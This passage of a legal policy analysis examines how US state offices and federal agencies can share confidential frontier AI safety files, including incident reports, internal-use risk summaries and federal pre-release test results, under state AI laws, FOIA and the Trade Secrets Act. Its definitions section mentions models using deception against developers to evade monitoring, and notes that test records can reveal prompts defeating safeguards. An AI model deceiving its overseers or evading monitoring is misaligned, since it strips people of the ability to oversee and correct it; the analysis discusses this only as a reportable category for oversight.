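# Sharing confidential frontier AI safety information between federal and state authorities

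## What confidential safety information governments collect from AI developers

Companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models now give American governments a good deal of information about what can go wrong with them. They publish some of it and share the rest in confidence: reports of safety failures, summaries of the risk in using a model inside the company, and models for federal staff to test before release. Laws in three states require some of this, and companies volunteer some of it to the federal government. The recipients are emergency-management offices in California and Illinois, a financial regulator in New York, and a standards body in the US Department of Commerce.

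One of these offices will eventually hold a document that another government wants. For example, a federal tester might ask California's Office of Emergency Services for a developer's report of a model that deceived the company's monitoring. The office would need to know whether state law allows it to share the report, whether anything requires it to, and whether a reporter or a rival company could then obtain the report from the federal agency. A federal agency would face similar questions if a state attorney general asked what its testers had found in a model.

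### Who collects what in December 2026

The state laws apply to "frontier developers", companies that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They put heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, whose corporate groups had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

California's SB 53 is the only one of the three laws in force. California enacted it on 29 September 2025 (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Cal OES, the receiving office, 2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (law-firm alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and Illinois followed on 6 July (Digital Policy Alert, *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*, 2026). Both of the newer laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

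At the federal level, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. The terms of these agreements can limit what CAISI passes on. A White House executive order of June 2026 set up another voluntary framework. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), it allows certain frontier developers to share models with the federal government before public release, so that the government can assess them for national security and cybersecurity.

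| Source of the information | Receiving office | What the developer provides | Compulsory? | Effective date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports within 15 days of discovery; from large developers, summaries of risk assessments on internal use | Yes | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Incident reports within 72 hours; from large developers, internal-use summaries (normally every three months) and a statement of ownership and contacts | Yes | 1 January 2027 |
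| Illinois, SB 315 | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; incident reports and audits go to the Attorney General as well | Incident reports within 72 hours; from large developers, internal-use summaries (normally every three months), a statement of ownership and contacts, and a redacted audit report | Yes | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| CAISI agreements | CAISI, US Department of Commerce | Access to models for testing, including before release | No | No statutory date; each agreement has its own |

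### What the files contain

Incident reports require little information. In Counsel Stack's copy of the California statute, the reporting form has four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. New York and Illinois copied the list. A first report could fit on one page, and technical detail is more likely to come later, in an amended report or in answers to the office's questions.

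The range of events that trigger a report is also narrow. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* define a "critical safety incident" in the same words, as any of these:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
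- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, meaning one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than fifty people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test built to provoke this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk.

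Only the deception item can cover a near miss, because the others apply only after someone has been harmed or property has been damaged. A state office may therefore go a long time without receiving a mandatory report, and the reports it does receive may well concern models that deceived their developers.

Developers run their newest models inside the company, sometimes before anyone outside knows that the models exist. Summaries of internal-use risk cover the catastrophic risk from this use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Developers submit them on a schedule, whether or not anything has gone wrong. California and Illinois restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. New York's wording, "authorized to know," is a little looser.

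Illinois will add an outside audit in 2028. The auditor gets unredacted material, though the developer may insist that the auditor read it on the premises or take no notes. The auditor then reports on how far the company has complied with the act and how good its internal controls are. The company sends only a redacted copy of the report to the emergency agency and the Attorney General, and the same redactions apply if either office asks for access. The audit provisions do not require a developer to give them the unredacted version. But the act exempts any unredacted audit the two offices possess from public-records requests, so the drafters foresaw that one might reach them, perhaps through an investigation. A federal official who wants the full audit should probably ask the company, which must keep an unredacted copy for as long as the model is deployed plus five years.

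The federal government also holds the results of tests it runs on models before release. These can be the most sensitive documents, because a useful test result records exactly what the tester did. If a set of prompts defeated a safeguard, anyone who obtains the record could use them to do the same until the developer fixes the weakness.

That example shows most of the harm disclosure can do. Under the state laws, officials are to weigh the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security before they pass a report on, and one document can pose several of these risks. An account of how a model evaded monitoring helps engineers fix the monitoring, but it also helps anyone who wants another model to evade it. A summary of the risks from a developer's internal use of its models can reveal to competitors that an unreleased model exists and roughly what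 it can do. Disclosure can also lead companies that volunteer their models for government testing to stop.

Some of the information in a confidential file may already be public. New York and Illinois require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results with each new frontier model, redacted where necessary. An official who receives a request for the file should first compare it with the published version to identify what still needs protection.

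### The legal terms

A trade secret is information, such as a method of training a model, that has value because competitors lack it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep from them. Confidential business information is a wider category that includes release dates, contract terms, the cost of a safety programme and other commercial facts that a company keeps private, even though they may not meet the test for a trade secret. When the state laws list the risks to weigh before onward sharing, they name trade secrets but not confidential business information. The Illinois act does mention confidential business information in a provision that lets developers impose security rules on auditors. The laws' wording therefore gives a developer less support for protecting its launch plans than its training methods.

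A public-records law lets anyone request government documents. The federal one, the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), covers federal agencies, and each state has its own law for its own agencies. All of them have exemptions, and an exemption usually permits an office to refuse a request without forbidding it to release the document. All three frontier AI laws exempt incident reports and internal-use assessments from the state's public-records law, but the edges of those exemptions need care:

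- Where an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, and that authority may be a police force. The exemptions cover reports to the named state offices, so a warning to a city police department would need protection from some other exemption.
- New York's exemption covers internal-use assessments under section 1421 of its act, while the duty to file the summaries sits in section 1422. A court would probably read the two together, but a requester has something to argue with.
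- The ownership statements that New York and Illinois collect do not appear in either act's list of exempt records.

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. Congress can preempt state law expressly, with a clause that bars states from regulating a subject, and courts can find preemption by implication when a state law conflicts with a federal one. "Floor" preemption displaces only state laws that are less protective than the federal standard. If Congress displaced state reporting duties without replacing them, AI developers would no longer be required to file those reports.

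### Authority, duty and protection

The official in Sacramento has three separate legal questions, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

All three state laws ordinarily allow the office that receives an incident report to share it with other governments. The public-records exemption does not prevent this, because the exemption covers requests from the public, not transfers between agencies.

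If a law says only that an official "may" share information, the official can usually refuse a federal request when there is good reason to. New York goes slightly further for one recipient by requiring its office to consider sending reports to the state's own Attorney General, though the office can still decline.

A state's public-records exemption covers only state files. When a state sends a report to a federal agency, the report will normally become a federal record as well, open to requests under FOIA, and the agency must find a ground in federal law to withhold it. New York's act provides that reports remain exempt after its office sends them to another governmental entity, but the exemption it extends is the one in New York's public-records law. That helps if the recipient is another New York agency, but not if it is a federal one, because a state legislature cannot add exemptions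 to FOIA.

The questions have different answers when a federal agency has the document first. CAISI may have promised a developer not to share test results, in which case the agreement matters as much as the statute.

### Whether federal law compels incident reports

As of early December 2026, no federal statute appears to require frontier developers, as such, to report AI safety incidents. The evidence is indirect but consistent. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported on 2 December that states were legislating in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation. A House discussion draft from earlier in the year, the Great American AI Act, would have created a duty to report incidents to CAISI within 15 days, or within 24 hours where lives were at imminent risk, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains. The draft's sponsors, Representatives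 Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe Trahan as still reworking it. They also note that a business leaders' group, the Leadership Now Project, was calling for mandatory AI incident reporting in November, which suggests that no such requirement existed.

Federal reporting duties that aren't specific to AI can still apply to an event at an AI company. For example, securities rules may require a listed company to disclose a serious cyberattack. That requirement is quite different from a duty to tell the government that a model deceived its developer.

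### Why each government wants the other's files

The main reason for federal officials to care about state files is that developers have no federal duty to report safety information. Unless a developer volunteers the facts to CAISI, the only official account of an incident may be in California's files or, from January, those of New York or Illinois. These states have small, new programmes and no obvious way to judge whether a stolen model matters to national security. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah and a critic of federal preemption, told the panel that Keith covered that the federal government should address catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep authority over matters such as fraud and children's safety online.

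States want federal test results because they have to decide whether to believe what developers tell them. New York's act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. Knowing what federal testers found, and when the company learned of it, would help a state considerably in proving such a case. California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced a lawsuit in November that accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Records of federal tests could be valuable evidence in such a suit, so a developer might hesitate to volunteer for the tests if it expected the results to reach a state prosecutor.

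### The federal campaign against state AI laws

The federal government has made cooperation harder by attacking state AI laws over the past year. Under Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025, the Justice Department had to set up an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of contesting such laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The order also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband grant programme. The privacy group EPIC argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws by executive order. Colorado still came under pressure when the Justice Department sued over its AI Act, and it replaced the act in May 2026, before any court had ruled.

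In Utah, Fiefia's HB 286 would have required AI developers to report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a White House letter of 12 February that categorically opposed the bill. It had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the state Senate.

The Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force, announced on 5 November 2026, has replaced the litigation task force. It has taken over the old task force's staff and open matters, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. Its remit is much broader, and includes criminal enforcement, misuse of AI by foreign states and coordination of the department's affirmative civil litigation, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The FBI also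 has a seat on the task force.

If foreign agents steal a model's weights, the Justice Department is an obvious recipient for a state's report, and the task force has a legitimate interest in reading it. But the same task force has taken over the lawsuits against state AI laws, and its lawyers could learn from a state's incident files how the reporting scheme works and what it costs developers. A California official therefore has reason to ask which federal office will receive a report, and whether that office will let the department's civil litigators see it, before she sends anything.

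## Sending a state's reports to the federal government

If the California official is satisfied with who in Washington will read the report, she can proceed in five steps: confirm that she has the legal power to send this particular document, weigh the risks named in the statute, get a written promise of confidentiality, send the document, and record what she did. She should confirm the power first because it covers some of the documents in her files but probably not others. She needs the promise before she sends the document because she will have little leverage once the federal agency has a copy.

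### The power to send

Section 22757.13(e) of California's Business and Professions Code covers two kinds of document: critical safety incident reports and covered employees' reports. Either the Office of Emergency Services or the Attorney General "may transmit" them to the federal government, as well as to the Governor, the Legislature and appropriate state agencies. The section does not name a federal agency, so CAISI, the FBI and the Justice Department's civil litigators all qualify, and the office sending a report has to choose among them.

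Members of the public can report incidents through the same mechanism as developers. The transfer clause does not distinguish between their reports and developers' reports, so the office can send either to the federal government.

Covered employees are staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk before anyone has been hurt, so their warnings can reach the government earlier than the company's. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also protects them if they report directly to a federal authority, which leaves the state nothing to transfer. But an employee may not know which authority to choose, because no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*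 (early 2026).

An older rule governs employee reports made through the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. The Attorney General must refer hotline calls to the appropriate government authority, according to *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. During the initial review, the office handling the call must keep the identities of the caller and the employer confidential.

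### Summaries of internal-use risk

It is much less clear that California can send the summaries that large developers file on the risks of using models internally. The transfer clause mentions incident reports and employee reports but not these summaries, which developers must file under a different section, 22757.12(d). The next subdivision, which exempts documents from the public-records law, lists internal-use assessments alongside those two kinds of report, so the drafters probably left them out of the transfer clause deliberately. The committee's analysis supports this reading. It describes the transfer power as covering incident and employee reports, and the summaries as confidential documents for the Office of Emergency Services.

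There are also arguments for allowing a transfer. The section does not forbid one, and agencies often share documents without express permission. The office must limit access to "personnel with a specific need to know", and the statute does not require those personnel to work for the state, so a federal specialist might qualify. But this rule restricts access to the summaries, so it would be odd to read it as a power to send them. The Legislature would also have had little need for the transfer clause if the need-to-know rule already authorized transfers.

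The official should therefore assume that she lacks express power to send a summary. She can ask the developer to consent, or suggest that the federal agency ask the developer for its own copy. Asking will become easier in January in New York and Illinois, where large developers will have to name a contact to receive inquiries from the state office "or other governmental entities". But neither state's act requires the developer to hand anything over in response.

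Some incident reports fall under both the power to share and the need-to-know limit. California's form includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use of a model, and the need-to-know limit applies to "any reports related to internal use". If a model deceived its developer's monitoring while running inside the company, the office has the power to send the report but should send it only to named people who need it. The office should not attach the developer's risk summary as background.

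### How New York and Illinois differ

The three acts' transfer clauses vary more than Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) suggests. It describes the Illinois act as closely following the definitions, thresholds and structure of the other two.

New York's office may send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities". The act does not define the phrase, but its ordinary meaning includes federal agencies. This is the broadest of the three powers, and it shows that a legislature can easily name the summaries if it wants them shared. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the sponsor's announcement when the governor first signed the RAISE Act, listed wider access to incident reports among the act's additions to California's law.

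Illinois allows its Attorney General or its emergency agency to send only incident reports. The transfer clause leaves out summaries, employee reports and unredacted audits, although the act's list of exempt records mentions all of them. That list also cites the wrong section. It exempts employee reports made "under Section 30", but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20, and Section 30 covers how the act interacts with other laws. A court might well correct the error. Until the legislature amends the act, an Illinois official has no express power to send an employee's report, and whether the original is exempt is open to argument.

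| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents the office may send | Incident reports; employee reports | Incident reports; internal-use summaries | Incident reports |
| Federal recipients | "the federal government" | "other governmental entities" | "the federal government" |
| Risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security | Office must "strongly consider" them | Office may consider them | Office must "strongly consider" them |
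| State exemption after transfer | Depends on the general waiver rule | Act preserves it for transmitted reports | Act has no clause on this |
| State's copy if the developer follows a federal standard | Not guaranteed | Developer must send one at the same time | Not guaranteed |
| First annual report on incidents | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |

### Weighing the risks

California's official must "strongly consider" any risks related to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. The statute does not set a level of risk at which she must refuse to send a report, so she could lawfully send one even after finding a serious risk to a trade secret. It also does not require her to notify the developer or hear its objections.

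A developer challenging the transfer would therefore probably do better to argue that the office never considered the risks than that it weighed them badly. The office could answer most of the first argument by writing a page of reasons before it sends the report.

An official's reasons for sharing or withholding a report should be specific to that report. If it describes how a model evaded monitoring, she should ask whether it also reveals how the monitoring works, which could expose both a trade secret and a security weakness. She can often reduce the risk without refusing, by first sending only the four items on the reporting form. Those may be enough for a federal agency to decide whether it has a role, and the technical detail can wait until the agency explains why it needs that detail. National security and public safety can also be reasons to share a report quickly. If someone has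 stolen a model's weights, withholding the report may be riskier than sending it.

California's list does not include the risk of identifying the employee who made a report. The Attorney General's annual report on employee disclosures must not compromise a covered employee's confidentiality, but the transfer clause has no such requirement. The official should consider this risk too. Deleting the name may not be enough, because on a small safety team the facts in the report can show who wrote it.

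New York's office does not have to carry out the exercise. The act instead suggests factors for it to consider, most of which favor sharing: the severity of the incident, any continuing risk, the office's legal obligations, the need to coordinate with other agencies and the availability of information.

### Whether sharing forfeits the state exemption

Under section 7921.505 of California's Government Code, an agency that gives an exempt record to a member of the public generally waives the exemption, so it can no longer refuse the record to others who ask. A newspaper might argue that California waived the exemption for an incident report by sending it to the federal government.

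The argument should fail because the definition of "member of the public" in FindLaw's *California Code, Government Code* excludes officers, employees and agents of federal agencies acting within the scope of their jobs. A 2015 decision of the California Court of Appeal supports this reading. In a passage quoted by Alexi, a legal research site, the court held that waiver occurs "only if the agency discloses a document to a member of the public". The court found no waiver where a city had shared a report in confidence with officers who had a right to review it.

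The official can also rely on an exception to the waiver rule. The fifth exception in Public.Law's *Government Code section 7921.505* covers disclosure to a governmental agency that agrees to treat the material as confidential. Only people the agency's head has authorized in writing may obtain it. The section's predecessor, which was worded almost identically, also limited the purposes for which the agency could use the material (*Cal. Gov. Code § 6254.5*). Another exception covers disclosures made through legal proceedings or as otherwise required by law, which would help if a federal agency obtained the report by subpoena. It does not cover an ordinary transfer under SB 53, because that transfer is voluntary.

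If federal employees aren't members of the public, the agreement may be unnecessary for preserving California's exemption. It is still worth having. The federal agency may want to show the report to a contractor or an outside expert, whose status as an "agent" is easier to dispute. The agreement is also the official's only real means of controlling what happens next. It should provide that:

- the agency will keep the report confidential, along with any notes or analysis that reveal its contents;
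- the head of the agency will authorize each reader in writing;
- the agency will use the report for a stated purpose, and will ask the state before using it for anything else, including litigation over state AI laws;
- the agency will not pass the report to another office without the state's agreement;
- the agency will tell both the state and the developer about any request or subpoena for the report, in time for them to object.

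Because CAISI is part of a larger department, the "person in charge of the agency" in the authorization requirement could mean CAISI's director or somebody well above the director. The safest course is to get a signature from the more senior official, or a written delegation from that person.

New York's act preserves the state exemption for "any report transmitted", but the sentence authorizing transmission distinguishes reports from summaries. A requester could therefore argue that a summary loses its exemption when the state sends it to the federal government. The better reading is that summaries keep the exemption, because the act elsewhere calls them a "report of assessments". Illinois has no clause on onward sharing, and its officials should obtain the same agreement as California's officials.

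### The report in federal files

None of this governs the federal agency's copy. FOIA applies to "agency records", and in *Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989) the Supreme Court held that these include documents an agency obtained from someone else, if it controls them at the time of the request. A state's report can meet that test, and the agency's promise to California cannot override FOIA. The promise is useful mainly as evidence that the information was confidential when the agency received it.

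The agency will usually look first to Exemption 4, which protects confidential commercial information. The personal privacy exemption may also cover an employee's name. The exemption for internal government deliberations is a poor fit because it covers memoranda within and between agencies, and FOIA does not define a state as an agency.

Part of the law-enforcement exemption, 7(D), protects information compiled for law enforcement that could identify a confidential source, and it expressly includes state agencies as possible sources. In a criminal investigation or a lawful national security intelligence investigation, it also protects the information the source supplied. The FBI could therefore have a stronger ground for withholding a state's report than CAISI, which isn't a law-enforcement body. This puts California in an uncomfortable position, because the FBI is part of the Justice Department,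 which also sues states over their AI laws.

The developer might not hear in time about a request for its information. Executive Order 12600, from 1987, generally requires federal agencies to notify whoever submitted confidential commercial information before releasing it. The order treats a state government as a possible submitter. If California sent the report, the agency could notify only California and consider its duty done. The agreement should therefore name both the state and the developer as parties to notify.

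The state can avoid most of these problems by letting a federal official read the report without taking a copy. A power to transmit a document should include the lesser power to show it. Showing the report is often enough for a first look, but the official's notes would still be federal records, and an investigator will eventually want the document itself.

### Sending the report and recording the transfer

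The official should mark the report as confidential and send it only to the people named in the agreement. Her record should include the legal power she relied on, her reasoning about each listed risk, the signed agreement, the recipients and the exact version she sent. The version matters because developers may amend their reports as they learn more. If California receives an amendment and doesn't pass it on, federal staff may act on information the developer has already corrected.

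SB 53 does not require this record or require either office to publish the fact of a transfer. The closest thing to public reporting is the Office of Emergency Services' annual report to the Legislature and the Governor, which contains "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents the office has reviewed. The report must omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of agency reports, lists the first due date as 1 January 2027. The Attorney General must produce a separate annual report on employee disclosures, starting on the same day.

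These reports will probably contain little that a federal agency can use, because there are so few companies in the field that it is hard to describe an incident without identifying the developer. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI counted only two publicly known frontier developers under the act, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI counted as large. That count is surely out of date, but a sentence about a model deceiving its developer during internal use could still point to a particular company. An office that takes anonymity seriously may publish little more than the total number of incidents.

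### When a developer follows a federal standard instead

So far, California has held the report that the federal government wanted. All three state laws contain a clause that lets a developer meet its state reporting duty by complying with a federal standard, which could leave the federal government holding a report that the state wants.

California's Office of Emergency Services may adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document that developers can follow to comply with section 22757.13. The federal text must set incident-reporting standards substantially equivalent to California's, or stricter, and must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. If a developer declares that it will follow the federal text, California treats it as complying with the section for as long as it does so. If the developer then breaks the federal standard, it also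 breaks California law. The office must withdraw the designation if the standard stops meeting these conditions.

The conditions mention guidance documents, so Congress might not have to act. If CAISI published guidance on reporting incidents to it, and the guidance was as demanding as the state law, California could designate that guidance.

New York requires a developer using this route to send the state's office a copy of any incident report that the federal standard requires, at the same time as it reports to the federal authorities. California and Illinois have no such requirement, and both provide that the federal standard "does not need to require" reporting to the state. A California developer could therefore report only to a federal agency, and the state would learn of the incident only if that agency chose to share the report.

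This would weaken enforcement too. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million from a large developer that fails to report an incident. To prove that a company had failed to report to a federal agency, the Attorney General would need to know what the agency had received. The annual report would also cover fewer incidents, because it includes only those that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed.

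The duty to provide internal-use summaries would mostly remain. The California and New York clauses cover only incident reporting, so large developers would still have to provide them there. Illinois is harder to predict. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (September 2026) interprets the Illinois clause as covering safety frameworks and audits as well as incident reports. The section of the Illinois act that covers frameworks and audits also requires the summaries, so a developer could argue that it may drop them too. But the act excuses a developer only "to the extent" that it meets the federal standard, so this argument is weak if the federal text contains nothing comparable.

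A federal contract could also keep a report from reaching California. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal entity and a frontier developer. If a testing agreement barred a company from disclosing what federal testers found, the company might claim that it could not report a related incident to California. The word "strictly" should keep the exception narrow, and a contract that permits disclosures required by law would create no conflict. But state officials can't assess the company's claim without seeing the contract.

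Designation still seems some way off. Morrison Foerster described it as something state agencies would do once suitable federal requirements existed, and no general federal duty to report AI safety incidents yet exists for a state to designate. Illinois's law, as written, puts the most pressure on its agency, which from January "shall" designate one or more federal standards, but a standard qualifies only if it also requires independent audits comparable to the state's. The firm also sees these clauses as a way to protect the state laws, since making room for federal rules makes a court less likely to find the laws impliedly preempted. The clauses would not protect the laws against an express preemption clause of the kind at issue in the debate over the FRONTIER Act.

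California could have sent incident reports to the federal government at any time this year without the public finding out, because the law doesn't require the state to announce it.

California's office can protect the state's access in advance by refusing to designate a federal standard until the federal agency agrees in writing to pass on each report when it arrives. The office "may" designate a standard but never has to, and the law does not stop it from preferring one that gives states a copy. Once developers have switched to the federal standard, California would have to threaten to revoke the designation to get the same promise.

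## Sending company information from a federal agency to a state

California law expressly allows the state's official to send incident reports to the federal government. Federal officials have no equivalent general power to send AI safety information to a state, and an official who sends a company's document without legal authority can commit a crime. Two federal statutes, one on infrastructure and one on cybersecurity, allow some transfers and keep the information confidential after the state receives it. They cover only some AI safety reports, and one of them is due to expire on 11 December 2026.

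Before she sends anything, the official needs to answer four questions:

- Is the document classified, or do export controls apply to it?
- Does a statute forbid her to release it?
- If so, does another law authorize this particular disclosure?
- Can the state keep the document confidential once it has a copy?

The last question is easy to overlook. FOIA's exemptions protect the federal agency's copy and have no effect on the state's.

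### Classified and export-controlled documents

The official should first check whether the information is classified, because a company's consent does not lift the restrictions on classified information. Executive Order 13526 (2009) requires anyone who reads classified information to have a security clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know the contents. State officials can meet these conditions, and Executive Order 13549 (2010) set up a clearance programme for them under the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). That order generally allows states to store classified information on their own premises only up to the Secret level. The official should check both orders for amendments, and then check whether anyone in the state's AI office holds a clearance.

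If nobody does, she can ask for an unclassified version. Federal agencies already produce unclassified versions of information about cyberattacks. PolicyRisk's *Sharing of Information by the Federal Government* (2026) describes procedures for giving classified threat information to people with security clearances and for sharing more widely whatever the government can declassify. A developer's own account of a theft is usually unclassified when it arrives, so the classified part of a file is more likely to be the government's assessment of who did it.

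Export controls are less of an obstacle. The main federal rules, the Export Administration Regulations, treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Giving the same technology to American citizens or permanent residents in a state office is not an export. The official therefore needs to know who will read the document and where the state will store it, because giving a foreign contractor access or storing the document on an overseas server could be an unlicensed export.

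### The Trade Secrets Act

The Trade Secrets Act, section 1905 of Title 18, covers much more than trade secrets. The U.S. Code's *Disclosure of confidential information generally* (2021) includes information that "concerns or relates to" a company's processes, operations, style of work, apparatus, confidential statistics or sources of income. Most of what a frontier developer tells the government in confidence will fit that list. So will many federal test results, because they relate to how the company's model operates.

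A federal employee breaks the Act if she "publishes, divulges, discloses, or makes known" such information to any extent "not authorized by law". Letting a state official read a document without taking a copy therefore still counts as disclosure. The punishment is a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and she must also lose her job. Few officials will want to risk this, although prosecutions are rare. TRAC's *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, a page from a group that tracks federal enforcement, lists two for fiscal year 2026.

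The Act doesn't bind the state official who receives the document. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived manual for prosecutors, lists federal employment as the first thing the government must prove. If someone in the state office leaks the document, any penalty has to come from another law.

Whether the agency may share the information then depends on what counts as "authorized by law". The leading case is *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979). Chrysler, a federal contractor, had to file reports on its employment of women and minorities, and it sued when a Defense Department agency decided to release some of them to a requester. The government argued that section 1905 applied only to leaks by individual employees. The Supreme Court disagreed, so a superior's approval does not make a disclosure lawful.

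The Court accepted that a regulation, as well as a statute, can authorize disclosure, but only if the regulation has the force of law. It must affect people's rights or obligations and rest on a power that Congress gave the agency, and the agency must have followed the proper procedures in making it. The Court found that the rules in Chrysler's case did not meet this standard. An internal policy or memorandum will not meet it either, and an executive order is unlikely to unless Congress has granted the power behind it.

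CAISI would probably have difficulty meeting this test. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has a general statutory power to cooperate with state governments. CAISI could argue that cooperation includes sharing test results. A developer would reply that Congress said nothing about confidential company information, and the developer probably has the better argument, because the Court in *Chrysler* looked for a closer connection between the grant of power and the disclosure. CAISI could reduce the doubt by issuing a regulation on sharing with states through public notice and comment, but it would still have to show that Congress had given it the power to do so.

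The simplest solution is the developer's written consent. The Act has no express exception for consent, but prosecuting someone for a transfer that the owner had approved would be hard to justify. Consent also deals with any confidentiality terms in the developer's research agreement with CAISI. The consent should name the document, the state office and the permitted uses.

An official who shares the information without the developer's consent should expect a challenge if the developer finds out. *Chrysler* held that companies cannot sue under the Trade Secrets Act, but they can ask a federal court to set aside an agency decision that violates it. The developer may not find out in time, because the 1987 executive order on notice to submitters deals with public-records requests and doesn't clearly require an agency to warn a company before sending its file to a state.

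### Whether sharing weakens the federal exemption

For decades, courts often decided whether FOIA's Exemption 4 protected a company's information by asking whether its release would cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019), a case about a newspaper's request to the Department of Agriculture for each store's food-stamp revenue.

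The Supreme Court held in *Argus Leader* that information is confidential under FOIA's Exemption 4 at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary. Unpublished safety information that a developer gives CAISI under a confidentiality agreement would probably meet both conditions. Since 2016, FOIA has also allowed agencies to withhold information only if they foresee some harm from its release or another law prohibits releasing it. Lower courts have disagreed about how much this requirement adds in Exemption 4 cases.

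FOIA's exemptions normally allow an agency to withhold information without requiring it to, but Exemption 4, which covers confidential company information, works more like a ban on disclosure. In *CNA Financial v. Donovan* (1987), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the Trade Secrets Act covers at least as much as Exemption 4. So a federal official who could withhold a document from a reporter under Exemption 4 normally needs separate legal authority to give it to a state.

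A confidential transfer to a state probably doesn't weaken the exemption. The first condition concerns how the owner treats the information, not whether an agency shares it. Courts usually find that disclosure forfeits an exemption only when the information has become public. In *Students Against Genocide v. Department of State* (2001), the same appeals court found no waiver where American officials had shown photographs to members of the United Nations Security Council without releasing them to the public. Some doubt remains because that case involved different exemptions, and neither it nor *Argus Leader* concerned an agency that had shared a company's safety file with a state.

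The greater danger is that the state will publish the document, after which the federal agency can no longer plausibly call the contents confidential. An agency could also undermine its own promises by announcing that it shares files with states that offer no protection, because later submitters would find it harder to show that they had an assurance of privacy.

The state will need its own legal ground for refusing public-records requests. California, New York and Illinois exempt records that federal law specifically protects from disclosure, but the Trade Secrets Act is weak support for that exemption because it restricts only federal personnel. The states' frontier AI laws don't clearly help either, because they exempt reports that developers and employees make under those laws and don't mention CAISI test results. Other exemptions, such as those for trade secrets, may apply to part of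 the document. A promise of confidentiality alone will not override a state's public-records law, so before sending anything, the federal official should ask the state which exemption it would use.

### The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002

After the September 2001 attacks, Congress solved this problem for critical infrastructure information. The White House had proposed a narrow FOIA exemption for information about infrastructure vulnerabilities. A House committee significantly expanded the exemption to cover this new and broad category, and added some of the protections industry wanted (Congressional Research Service, 2003).

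The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) describes this category as non-public information related to the security of critical infrastructure or the systems that support it. It includes information about actual and threatened attacks, security tests, risk assessments and past operational problems. Critical infrastructure means systems, such as the power grid, whose loss would badly damage the country's security, economy or public health.

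An AI safety report could qualify by showing that a model can attack someone else's infrastructure, for example by breaking into the controls of a water utility. This case is fairly easy because the definition covers potential attacks. A developer could also argue that its own models and data centres are critical infrastructure. Information technology is on the federal government's list of critical infrastructure sectors, but that doesn't make every company in the sector vital. The argument would be stronger for a model that hospitals and power companies rely on than for an unreleased one.

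There are three conditions on how the information arrives. The one that causes the most trouble for AI developers is that it must go to a "covered Federal agency", which the U.S. Code defines as only DHS. Information given only to CAISI does not qualify. A developer that wants the Act's protection should also submit the document to DHS, following the department's regulations (6 C.F.R. part 29).

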